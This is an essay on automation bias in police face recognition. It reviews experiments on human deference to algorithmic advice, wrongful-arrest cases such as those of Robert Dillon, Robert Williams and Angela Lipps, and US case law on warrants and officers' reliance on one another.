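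In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the 25% line. In 29, the AI's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. Yet the experts' estimates improved on average, from about 14 percentage points off to about 12. Whether the advice does more good than harm depends on whether a patient's treatment is decided by the 25% line or by the estimate itself.

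The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so experts who were right and then saw a wrong answer gave way more than 7% of the time. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts whose first estimate was close to 25% might have crossed that threshold on a second look anyway. Earlier medical studies, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found rates of 6% to 11% for the same kind of error.

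For half of the images, the experts faced a ten-second countdown. Correct answers turned wrong equally often with and without it, in 19 of 280 cases each, but the experts' estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is weak evidence. A firmer result, across all the images, is that the experts relied more on the program under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the same tendency with faces. Neither experiment involved stakes anything like those of the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, which a later section covers.

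More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. If a reviewer says she is sure after seeing the machine's answer, her statement is therefore hard to interpret.

People who know more about AI aren't always better at judging when to trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) expected that people with very little knowledge of AI would distrust it, people with a little more would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. To test this, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds, and said whether the plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then got advice, randomly right or wrong,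 that the survey attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and they could change their answer.

Among people advised by the AI, those with the least background in the subject switched answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. This supports the prediction about switching, but it doesn't necessarily show bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted changes towards both right and wrong advice. In the practice rounds, people had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 planes out of five, barely better than guessing, so most of them had good reason to listen to someone else. The figures also include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so people must have switched more often than these rates when it disagreed.

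The description of the adviser also mattered. When the survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training", people switched most for the human analyst. When it described the adviser as still in training, they switched more for the AI. As with the face labels, people deferred to humans as well as machines.

### When people discount the machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. Experiments have also found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation, in which lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Lee and colleagues summarise research on both and report a large experiment of their own, in which experts hardly responded to an algorithm.

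The experiment took place at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions season. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, which predicted the applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. The researchers built two versions of the scoring program from slightly different past data. The versions were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

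Showing the higher of two differing scores raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). With the usual margin of error, the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase to 5% would matter a great deal to them. Most of the score pairs also differed by only one or two points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the officers didn't obey the score, but weaker evidence that they ignored it.

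Other professionals have also limited their reliance on algorithms, according to studies that Lee and colleagues review. In a randomised trial, giving judges a risk assessment of people awaiting trial made little difference to their decisions overall. Judges in Virginia did respond to risk scores when sentencing, but used them less over time. Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score they saw misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

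Overriding an algorithm doesn't necessarily correct its errors, though. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In another experiment in the same review, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Such a group could override often enough to look independent in an organisation's statistics while still letting the worst errors through.

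The advice also helps in some tasks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which labels based on the scores of real face recognition software made people more accurate than they were without help. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* is about a harder task, finding the rare pair of different people among many genuine matches, as a passport officer must. The software helped there too, though it could also bias its users. To do better than either the software or a person working alone, a reviewer would have to correct the software's errors and defer to it when she is the one who is wrong. The few experiments on this suggest that people fall well short. Long use of AI may make this harder. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about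 6% lower three months after they began working with it.

These studies may disagree largely because their reviewers had different amounts of other information. The volunteers comparing faces had only two photographs and a label, while the admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and a whole file that the scoring program had only partly used. The officers were also choosing a class with several goals in mind. The effect of masks fits this explanation, since people relied on the algorithm more when they could see less of the face. If this is right, deference should increase along a chain like the one in the Dillon case, where each person received less information than the one before. The approver would then, through no fault of her own, be the most likely to defer.

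### One earlier answer or several

None of these experiments tests that directly, because each gives a person only one earlier answer to react to, rather than a flag that an analyst, a detective and a supervisor have all approved in turn. The volunteers who were told that a human had already compared the faces come closest, but they saw a single verdict from an unnamed stranger. Economists have tested information cascades in the laboratory by having students guess in turn which of two urns some coloured balls came from. Those students could see earlier guesses, but the experiments involved no machine, no professionals and no risk of anyone being arrested.

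The missing measurement matters a lot. In the previous section's example, 100 wrong flags went to three reviewers. If the second and third copied 7% of the time, like the volunteers with the face labels, about 1.3 wrong flags would get past all three, compared with 0.8 if everyone judged independently. Deference that mild would hardly explain the wrongful arrests. If they copied half the time, 7.2 would get through. Three approvals might influence the next person much more than one does, or only slightly more.

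## From a face recognition result to an arrest

When American police arrest the wrong person after a face recognition search, the lawsuit that follows often makes case notes and warrant requests public. These records show what each person involved knew, from the analyst who ran the search to the officers who made the arrest.

### How the search works

Police call the picture of the unknown person the probe image, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template. The software can list dozens or even hundreds of the closest faces, and the right one may be far down the list, as Dillon's lawyers explain in the ACLU's amended complaint. The stored photographs are mostly driving licence pictures and mugshots, in which people face the camera in good light, but probe images often come from surveillance cameras, which people rarely look into.

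A bigger police photo database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who happen to look like him. FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for agencies across the state, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs then gives

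10,000,000 comparisons × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent matches

on average. The chance of getting no innocent match at all is about 1 in 22,000. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 names, and if he isn't, all of the names are wrong. (The real number could be lower, because some people have several photographs in the database, or higher, because a blurry probe image makes mistakes more likely.) The police cameras on Ilford High Street compared each face with a watchlist of 16,843 people, so a search of 10 million gives coincidence about 600 times as many chances per face.

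An operator can set a higher similarity threshold, which raises the risk of missing the culprit, or have the software return a fixed number of the closest faces. With a fixed number, the operator gets a full list even if nobody on it looks much like the culprit.

### What "93 percent" means

Software makers choose the scale for their similarity scores. Some programs give a percentage and others a number from 0 to 1,000. A score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. To calculate the actual chance, someone would need to know how often two pictures of the same person score that high when the probe image is as poor as the one used in the search, how often pictures of different people do, and how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

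The same score can be weak or strong evidence, depending on the database searched. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the culprit is in the database and scores 93 or more, and that one stranger in a million scores that high. In a database of 10 million people, the search finds on average 0.3 culprits and 10 strangers, so about 3% of the people with such a score are the right person. Now suppose the same software compares the same photograph with only 10,000 people who live near the crime scene, and the chance of finding the culprit is still 30%. The search finds on average 0.3 culprits and 0.01 strangers, so about 97% of the people with such a score are the right person.

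Even a detective interested only in the top name needs the other candidates' scores. The top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than anyone else on the list, but how much more likely depends on the others. A top score of 93 stands out if the next is 61, but hardly does if nine others score 92. The investigator in Dillon's case allegedly never received the other scores and doesn't seem to have asked for them.

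### The analyst and the lead report

The analyst can reject every face on the list, which may be the most useful thing she does. This is hard because the software picked those faces for their likeness to the suspect. Even professional examiners make mistakes about 30% of the time in simulated searches, according to a figure Dillon's lawyers cite.

The report a detective receives can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, give the example of Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman whom police arrested on Maryland warrants. An investigator at a bank sent a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from "facial recognition software",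 but not who had run the search or how. The message to two other counties didn't mention the software and described the suspect as "recognized" and Williams as "a suspect in" the first county's investigation.

All of this information about Williams, who spent six months in jail, came from one search by a stranger on an email list. But a detective reading it could reasonably think that somebody who knew her had spotted her, and that colleagues in another county had also found something against her.

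### Why a witness may only repeat the match

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of other people, called fillers. The lineup in Dillon's case was weak evidence because the software had already selected him for looking like the person police were seeking. If police instead suspect a man because his car was outside a shop, they have no particular reason to expect him to look like the thief, so a witness who picks him out gives them new evidence.

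Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, an innocent man suspected because of his car 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. Her choice has a likelihood ratio of 12 if the suspect was found through his car, but only 1.5 if he was found through his resemblance to the culprit. If he was one of 11 equally likely matches, a ratio of 12 would raise the probability that he is guilty from 9% to 55%, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 13%. A judge who reads that a witness picked the suspect can't tell how strong that evidence is unless the affidavit also explains how he got into the lineup.

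Dillon's lawyers say that witnesses picked the wrong person from photographs in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. These cases show that witnesses make this mistake, but not how often, since a lineup in which the witness rejected the lookalike would probably not have led to an arrest. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two photographs, which is even weaker evidence than a witness's identification.

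### Robert Williams in Detroit

The best-known early case began with a theft of watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police searched 49 million photographs for a match to a still from the shop's video, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020. The search returned a photograph of Robert Williams from a driving licence that had since expired. The report sent to the Detroit police carried a prominent warning that it was only a lead and not a positive identification.

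The detective, Donald Bussa, put the photograph in a six-photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but hadn't seen the thief in person. She was comparing Williams's face with the same footage the software had used, so her choice added little independent evidence to the search result.

According to the ACLU's complaint, Bussa did not try to find out where Williams had been. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit. The detectives also took no statements from people who had been in the shop and collected no fingerprints or DNA. In January 2020 police arrested Williams and held him for about 30 hours.

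The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* page summarises the lawsuit, in which Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant request, and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time. The city later settled and agreed to tighter rules, so no trial decided what the detective had concealed or failed to notice, though Williams was clearly the wrong man.

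### Robert Dillon in Florida

By the time of Dillon's case, the Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy. Under a 2022 order, results from FACES were "strictly investigative leads", and officers had to base any action on "the agency's own identity determination". As outlined earlier, what followed was photographs of a screen, a "93% match", a witness's pick and a warrant. The table shows what information each person had. The assumptions in it are inferred from what people did, and most of the rest comes from Dillon's side.

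| Person | Had | Seems to have assumed | Could have checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer at the restaurant | The surveillance video | Photographs of the screen would do | Whether the restaurant could supply the video file |
| Sergeant who ran the search | Poor stills and the software's results | The investigator would treat the name as a lead | Whether the stills were good enough to search |
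| Investigator | A name, a score, the video and the manager's account | The software had found the right man | Order records, older video, Dillon's scar |
| Restaurant manager | A memory more than two months old and six photographs | The man was one of the six | Very little, though she could have picked nobody |
| Judge | The affidavit | It contained the important facts | Where Dillon lived and how the search worked |
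| Arresting deputy | A warrant from another county | Jacksonville had done the work | Very little at the door |

The investigator, Scott O'Connell, received the sergeant's email on 15 December 2023 and called Dillon the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon mentioned his scar and agreed to let local police visit him. He then rang the police in Fort Myers, where an employee thought the call was a hoax, and the police in Jacksonville Beach, where the person who answered thought it was a scam. If Dillon's account is right, O'Connell had made up his mind within hours of getting the name. The account rests largely on Dillon's memory because, according to his lawyers, O'Connell's case file has no record of the call with Dillon.

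The licence plate search came next and found no sighting over three days. That is fairly weak evidence, because plate readers don't cover every road and Dillon could have come in someone else's car. A search covering several months would have been a much better test, because a man who lived 300 miles away could hardly be a regular customer without leaving some trace. The manager told O'Connell that the suspect had stopped coming in after the incident, which is how a local man might behave if he knew the police were looking for him.

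The food order was probably the best check the police missed. The man in the video collected a meal without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he had ordered online or with the restaurant's app. The order should have led to a payment card, a phone number or an email address, but the lawyers believe the police never asked for this information. The name on the order would have been independent of the software, unlike another look at the face.

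The manager was in some ways a good witness because she had seen the suspect several times before. But another officer showed her the six photographs one by one and then all together, which let her pick the one that looked most like the suspect. The affidavit described the procedure as "sequential". The police never showed the child photographs.

Dillon's lawyers believe O'Connell then did nothing on the case for six months before asking for a warrant at the end of July 2024. On 26 August a deputy came to Dillon's door, and his wife said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The deputy answered, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

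The agencies disagree about who should have caught the mistake. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belongs solely to the local prosecutors, the State Attorney's Office. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose sergeant had run the search, said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), said results are "never 'matches'" and that only the officer who misused one was liable. The agencies were defending themselves, so their statements don't prove what anyone thought at the time, but the statements fit the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists describe.

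Some basic facts are still unsettled. Dillon's lawyers wrote in the first version of the lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), that the Jacksonville sheriff's office used FACES for its searches. The amended version lists FACES as only one of the systems the office could use, and it no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The quotations from O'Connell's notes and the warrant are probably accurate because they are easy to verify. The claims about the quality of the stills and the lack of a warning in the email still need proof.

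### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

In Angela Lipps's case, the software may not have made a mistake. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran a face search on the photograph from a fake card, not on the surveillance pictures of the woman using it. They used software from Clearview AI, a company that collects face photographs from the internet, and it returned a social media picture of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police chief called the result a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

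A person who uses a fake card may not be the person in its photograph, as Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Even a perfect search would have shown only whose picture was on the card.

West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. They gave Lipps's name to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. Fargo's detectives then made two wrong or untested assumptions that a short email to West Fargo could have cleared up: that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, and that the card was the one from Fargo's own case on 9 May. Zibolski described both assumptions at a press conference, reported in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

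Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, checked the result by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence. A detective wrote in court documents that she seemed to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reported that her lawyers say her build, face and tattoos were all different from the suspect's. The Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. Judging by Dillon's experience, a call might not have helped, but she could have told them about the bank records that eventually freed her.

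According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps's lawyers allege that Heck didn't disclose in his warrant request that the search had used the card's photograph, or that such a result is only a lead. The first allegation is hard to reconcile with Zibolski's account, because a detective who thought West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures couldn't have disclosed that it hadn't. Heck may have hidden the weakness of his evidence or may not have known about it, but the judge would have seen the same request in either case.

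US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. Part of that time overlapped with a separate matter over alleged probation violations in Tennessee, so the face search may not explain all of it. On 30 October officers brought her to the county jail in Fargo, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

Fargo's police say they didn't learn she was there until 5 December, five weeks later, according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). Her lawyer told them about the alibi on 12 December, and 11 days later, on 23 December, the prosecutor, the judge and the detective agreed to drop the charges. By the time she left jail the next day, she had spent 163 days in custody, which news reports usually round up to six months, and had lost her home, her car and her dog.

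In March 2026, Zibolski defended his department's "checks and balances", then admitted mistakes a week later. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reported that the department had initially said its detectives used a tool from the state's intelligence centre. So eight months after the arrest, the department still didn't know where its lead had come from. It then sent the surveillance pictures to the state centre, and other people's names came up.

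The police have admitted their wrong assumptions, and nobody seems to dispute the main dates. There is still a dispute over what Heck knew and how much Lipps resembled the woman in the video. The city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Prosecutors could bring the charges again if they found new evidence. In March, Zibolski said the police still didn't know who was involved.

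### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The most widely cited count, the ACLU's, was 15 people in June 2026, when the group announced Dillon's lawsuit in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least 17 cases are publicly known. The ACLU's list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, whose lawsuit ID Tech covered, and a man named Perryman in Minnesota. Perryman is a client of the ACLU's own Minnesota branch, which says he was about five inches taller than the suspect and had forearm tattoos, which the suspect did not.

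Cases can take years to come out. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public. Some people were probably jailed because of a false match in 2025 or 2026 in cases that aren't public yet.

Other cases are hard to classify. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used FACES to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine. The software had given the match a low confidence rating, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history. Lynch, who isn't among the 15, maintained that the match was false, and the courts didn't give him enough information about the search to challenge it.

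Defence lawyers cite a January 2025 Washington Post investigation in NACDL's *State v. Tolbert brief*. The Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their face searches and found that 15 had arrested people the software picked out, despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of the 15 broke their own policies by doing so. The investigation is better evidence about police habits than a list of lawsuits, because the reporters didn't start from arrests that had gone wrong. But some of the people arrested were surely guilty, and departments that keep detailed records may not be typical.

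None of this gives an error rate, which would be the number of wrongful arrests divided by the number of all arrests that followed a face search. Nobody counts either nationally. Most departments don't have to report their searches, and some warrant requests don't mention the software, so the defendant may never find out it was used. The seventeen known cases could be nearly all of the wrongful arrests or a small fraction of them.

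### The case for face searches

Police have a good argument that these cases are rare exceptions in a useful system. New York's police reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. Their analysts found possible matches in 2,510 of them, including 68 murders and 66 rapes. About three quarters of the requests ended without a name going to a detective, which suggests that the analysts did more than pass on whatever the software produced. The figures don't show how many possible matches led to convictions, but it would be surprising if none of those murder and rape investigations had benefited.

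The software is also much better than it used to be. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests programs from many companies. In its 2018 evaluation, which used 26.6 million photographs, the best programs failed to find the right face in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. The leading programs have improved further since. Supporters can fairly add that eyewitnesses and anonymous tips also send police after innocent people, and that a good face search may clear someone a witness wrongly accused.

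But that 0.2% is how often the software misses a person who is in the database, measured mostly on decent photographs. An innocent person is in most danger when the culprit isn't in the database, because the software then has no correct match to find. Better software could return a more convincing lookalike, and it would not have helped Lipps, because the police had searched for the wrong face. Studies cited by Yu and Wessler found more false matches for women, people of colour, the young and the elderly, and most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black.

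The police's other main argument is that their rules already require corroboration, so officers who break them are at fault. The three cases support this only in part. Detroit allegedly had no policy when police arrested Robert Williams, and Lipps's lawyers say the same of Fargo. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) is dated 25 March 2026, the day after Zibolski's press conference. These two arrests can't show that written rules fail, because there may have been none to follow.

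Jacksonville Beach had a rule, and Dillon's lawyers argue that it was part of the problem. The rule required officers to make their own "identity determination" but didn't define the term. An officer could read that as permission to put the software's match in a lineup, get a witness to pick that person and ask for a warrant. In other cities, officers ignored obvious physical differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

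## What the law lets each actor assume

The deputy who arrested Dillon said it was Jacksonville's investigation, and US law mostly let him rely on it. An officer holding another county's warrant doesn't have to redo the detective's work, and the judge who signs the warrant doesn't have to contact the suspect. Courts developed these rules in cases about anonymous letters, wanted posters, drug dogs and clerks' records. The Supreme Court hasn't decided when a face recognition match justifies an arrest, so lower courts have to work from those older cases.

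### How much evidence a judge needs

In Illinois v. Gates (1983), police had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and that Lance would fly down and drive the car back loaded with drugs. A detective learned that Lance had booked a flight. Federal agents then saw him go to a hotel room registered in his wife's name and drive north the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant based on these facts, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

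The Supreme Court upheld the warrant. Earlier cases had required police to show both how an informant knew something and why he was credible, which they can rarely do with an anonymous letter. The justices replaced this requirement with a "totality of the circumstances" test, in which the judge weighs everything in the affidavit together and decides whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence. An anonymous tip can therefore strongly support a warrant if police confirm enough of it.

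The checks in Gates were useful because they could easily have failed. Someone inventing an accusation would have been unlikely to guess Lance's travel plans. A detective's opinion that a face match resembles the original picture isn't a test of that kind, so a judge applying Gates properly should give it little weight.

But the Court has never set a minimum number of sources or a percentage. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), it let police arrest all three men in a car containing cocaine when none of them admitted to owning it. That case is a poor comparison for arresting anyone on a list of three candidates, though a prosecutor might make it. Three men sharing a small car may well be in business together, while strangers on a candidate list have nothing in common except their looks.

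### Acting on another officer's word

In Whiteley v. Warden (1971), a Wyoming sheriff had a tip naming two burglars. He swore a complaint that the men had committed the crime, but didn't mention the tip or give any other reason for thinking so. A magistrate issued a warrant, and police in another town arrested the men after hearing a radio bulletin. The Supreme Court held that officers who help carry out a warrant are "entitled to assume" that their colleagues gave the magistrate enough information to justify it. But it ruled the arrest unlawful because the sheriff had not given the magistrate that information.

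United States v. Hensley (1985) applied similar reasoning to a wanted flyer. Police in Ohio had issued it after an informant said that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in a robbery, and officers in Kentucky stopped him because of the flyer. The Court allowed the stop because the Ohio police had reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause that permits a brief stop. If the Ohio police had lacked that suspicion, the stop would have been illegal, although the Kentucky officers might have had a defence if Hensley sued them.

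Courts judge whether an arrest is lawful by what the officer who started the request knew. The grounds for arrest are no stronger because three police forces repeated the request. Similarly, copying an earlier approval without examining the result does not change the odds that the result is correct.

An arresting officer can rely on the warrant even when the suspect objects. In Baker v. McCollan (1979), a Texas sheriff's office held Linnie McCollan for several days because his brother had been using his identity. The Supreme Court said that an officer executing a valid warrant doesn't have to investigate every claim of innocence. The rule is understandable, since most people who claim innocence when arrested would do so whether or not it was true, but it removes one of the last chances to catch a mistake.

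### A dog's alert and a computer's

Police have relied on one kind of non-human detector, the drug-sniffing dog, for decades. In Florida v. Harris (2013), a dog alerted at the door of Harris's truck. The officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs the dog had been trained to detect. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong on the job. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It ruled that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, courts can presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause, unless the defendant offers conflicting evidence.

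The justices preferred controlled tests because field records can be misleading. Usually nobody finds out when a dog misses drugs in a passing car, and a dog that alerts to a car without drugs may have smelled some that were there an hour earlier.

A police lawyer could argue that NIST's evaluations certify face recognition software in the same way, and probably more rigorously. But a test only supports an alert made under similar conditions, so a good score on clear photographs is weak evidence that the software can match a phone picture of a blurry screen. Under Harris, defendants can also ask whether the handler cued the dog. The nearest equivalent in a face search is an analyst choosing one name from a list, which a defendant can't challenge unless he learns that there was a list.

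Base rates are a bigger problem for the analogy. In a made-up example, suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If police use it on cars they already have reason to suspect, and one in ten carries drugs, about 67% of its alerts are correct. If they use the same dog, with the same certificate, in a car park where one car in 1,000 carries drugs, only about 2% are correct. Searching millions of faces is more like the car park search, and in Harris the Supreme Court did not address how courts should allow for this.

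Police also discover a dog's mistake quickly. They search the car, find nothing and usually let the driver go, whereas prosecutors took 59 days to drop the charges against Dillon.

### What happens after a mistake

An unlawful arrest doesn't automatically have consequences for the police. A defendant can ask a court to exclude the evidence the police found, or a wrongly arrested person can sue for damages. The rules for both are much more lenient than Whiteley toward officers who relied on others.

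United States v. Leon (1984) allows prosecutors to use evidence from a search under a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it. The Court reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, and that it can't deter an officer who did what a judge authorized. This rule doesn't apply if the officer misled the judge, or if the affidavit was "so lacking in indicia of probable cause" that no reasonable officer would have trusted it. In a footnote that could be very useful in face recognition cases, the Court added that an officer can't get a warrant with a nearly empty affidavit and then send colleagues who know nothing about it to do the search. Courts must also consider the conduct of whoever supplied the information.

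Under Franks v. Delaware (1978), a defendant who challenges a false statement in a warrant affidavit must show that the officer made it deliberately or with "reckless disregard for the truth", not merely through carelessness. The court then removes the false statement and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still gives probable cause. Lower courts have extended this test to omissions by adding the missing facts and asking the same question.

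In *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, Torpey (2026) reported a new allegation by Dillon's lawyers that the judge who signed his warrant never saw contradictory face search results. If they prove it, they will still have to meet both parts of the test by showing that the omission was at least reckless and that it mattered.

The Cleveland murder case is a good test of Franks because the search of Qeyeon Tolbert's home led police to a gun they say was the murder weapon. Police had sent convenience-store footage to a state agency, which ran it through Clearview AI's software, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Tolbert was one of the people the software returned, and police then got a warrant for his home. In NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), defence and civil-liberties groups argue that the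 detective had been warned that the result was only a lead and then removed every mention of the technology from his affidavit. If they are right about the warning, it is harder to call the omission careless.

Courts are more lenient when police rely on a mistaken record. In Arizona v. Evans (1995), Phoenix police arrested a driver because their computer showed a warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier, apparently because court staff had failed to tell them. The Supreme Court still allowed the marijuana they found as evidence, because excluding it wouldn't deter court clerks, who have no stake in convictions. In a separate opinion, Justice O'Connor warned that police couldn't reasonably rely on a record system that has no way to ensure its accuracy and "routinely leads to false arrests".

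In Herring v. United States (2009), the police made the mistake themselves. A neighbouring county's computer showed a warrant for Bennie Herring that should have been removed five months earlier. A clerk noticed within about 15 minutes, but by then an officer had arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The Court voted five to four to admit the evidence because the error was isolated and only negligent. It said evidence could still be excluded for reckless police conduct or "recurring or systemic negligence". A defendant who was wrongly flagged once would struggle to prove a recurring problem unless the police department kept records of its other wrong flags.

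These cases can do little for an innocent person like Dillon, because there is usually no evidence to exclude. He can sue, but officers have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless the law had already made clear that their conduct was illegal. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts, and there may not be one involving new technology. In a 2023 ruling that isn't binding precedent, the Ninth Circuit held that officers who had arrested a woman for attempted child endangerment were immune because a reasonable officer could have thought there was probable cause. The judges didn't decide whether Nevada law covered what she had done, which left that question open for later cases.

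A signed warrant doesn't always protect the officer who asked for it. Under Malley v. Briggs (1986), the officer can be liable if any reasonable officer would have known that the affidavit, as written, was too weak. Plaintiffs can combine this with a Franks claim, which covers an affidavit that looks adequate only because the officer lied or left something out. One man brought both claims against two FBI agents in a *District Court Decision* (2012).

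In Messerschmidt v. Millender (2012), the Supreme Court counted approvals by a supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate as evidence that the officers had acted reasonably, although all three had seen essentially the officers' account. It may be fair to consider such approvals when deciding whether officers should pay damages, but they are poor evidence that the warrant was justified. The ruling also gives detectives a reason to collect signatures even if the people signing check nothing.

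### One wrong flag and nobody to blame

Suppose a camera in a phone shop records a thief. A state analyst runs the image through face recognition software and emails a detective the name of an innocent man, Reed, marked as only a lead. The detective thinks the pictures look alike and puts Reed in a photo lineup, and the shop assistant picks him. The detective then applies for an arrest warrant, writing that his investigation identified Reed and that a witness picked him out, but not mentioning the software. A judge signs the warrant. Two hundred miles away, an officer stops Reed for a broken tail light, sees the warrant on his computer and arrests him.

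| Person | May generally assume | Could lose protection by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | The detective will investigate the lead | Passing on something she knows is false |
| Detective | The judge would refuse an inadequate request | Misleading the judge, or swearing to an obviously weak case |
| Judge | The sworn facts are true | Almost nothing, since judges are immune from damages for rulings |
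| Arresting officer | The judge had enough information | Ignoring clear signs that he has the wrong man |

Nobody in the story lied, but they also never found out where Reed was on the day of the theft. His arrest may well be unlawful under Whiteley, because everything in the affidavit goes back to one resemblance. But if the detective was careless rather than reckless, perhaps because he honestly thought the lineup had settled the matter, Reed may get no money from anyone. If Reed had illegal pills in his pocket, prosecutors could probably use them as evidence.

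The outcome might have been different if Reed had told the detective that he was abroad that day and the detective had left this out of the warrant application. A court could then find that the detective had misled the judge. The law gives detectives a much stronger reason to disclose what they know than to find out more.

### Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, was investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent check. Police arrested Osorio in 2024 after a face recognition match, ID Tech reported. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. He then sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, the department's own policy treated matches only as leads that could not establish identity.

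Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. On 6 November 2026 Judge Meredith refused, finding that an arrest based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion would be unconstitutional and that Kilmer didn't have immunity at that stage.

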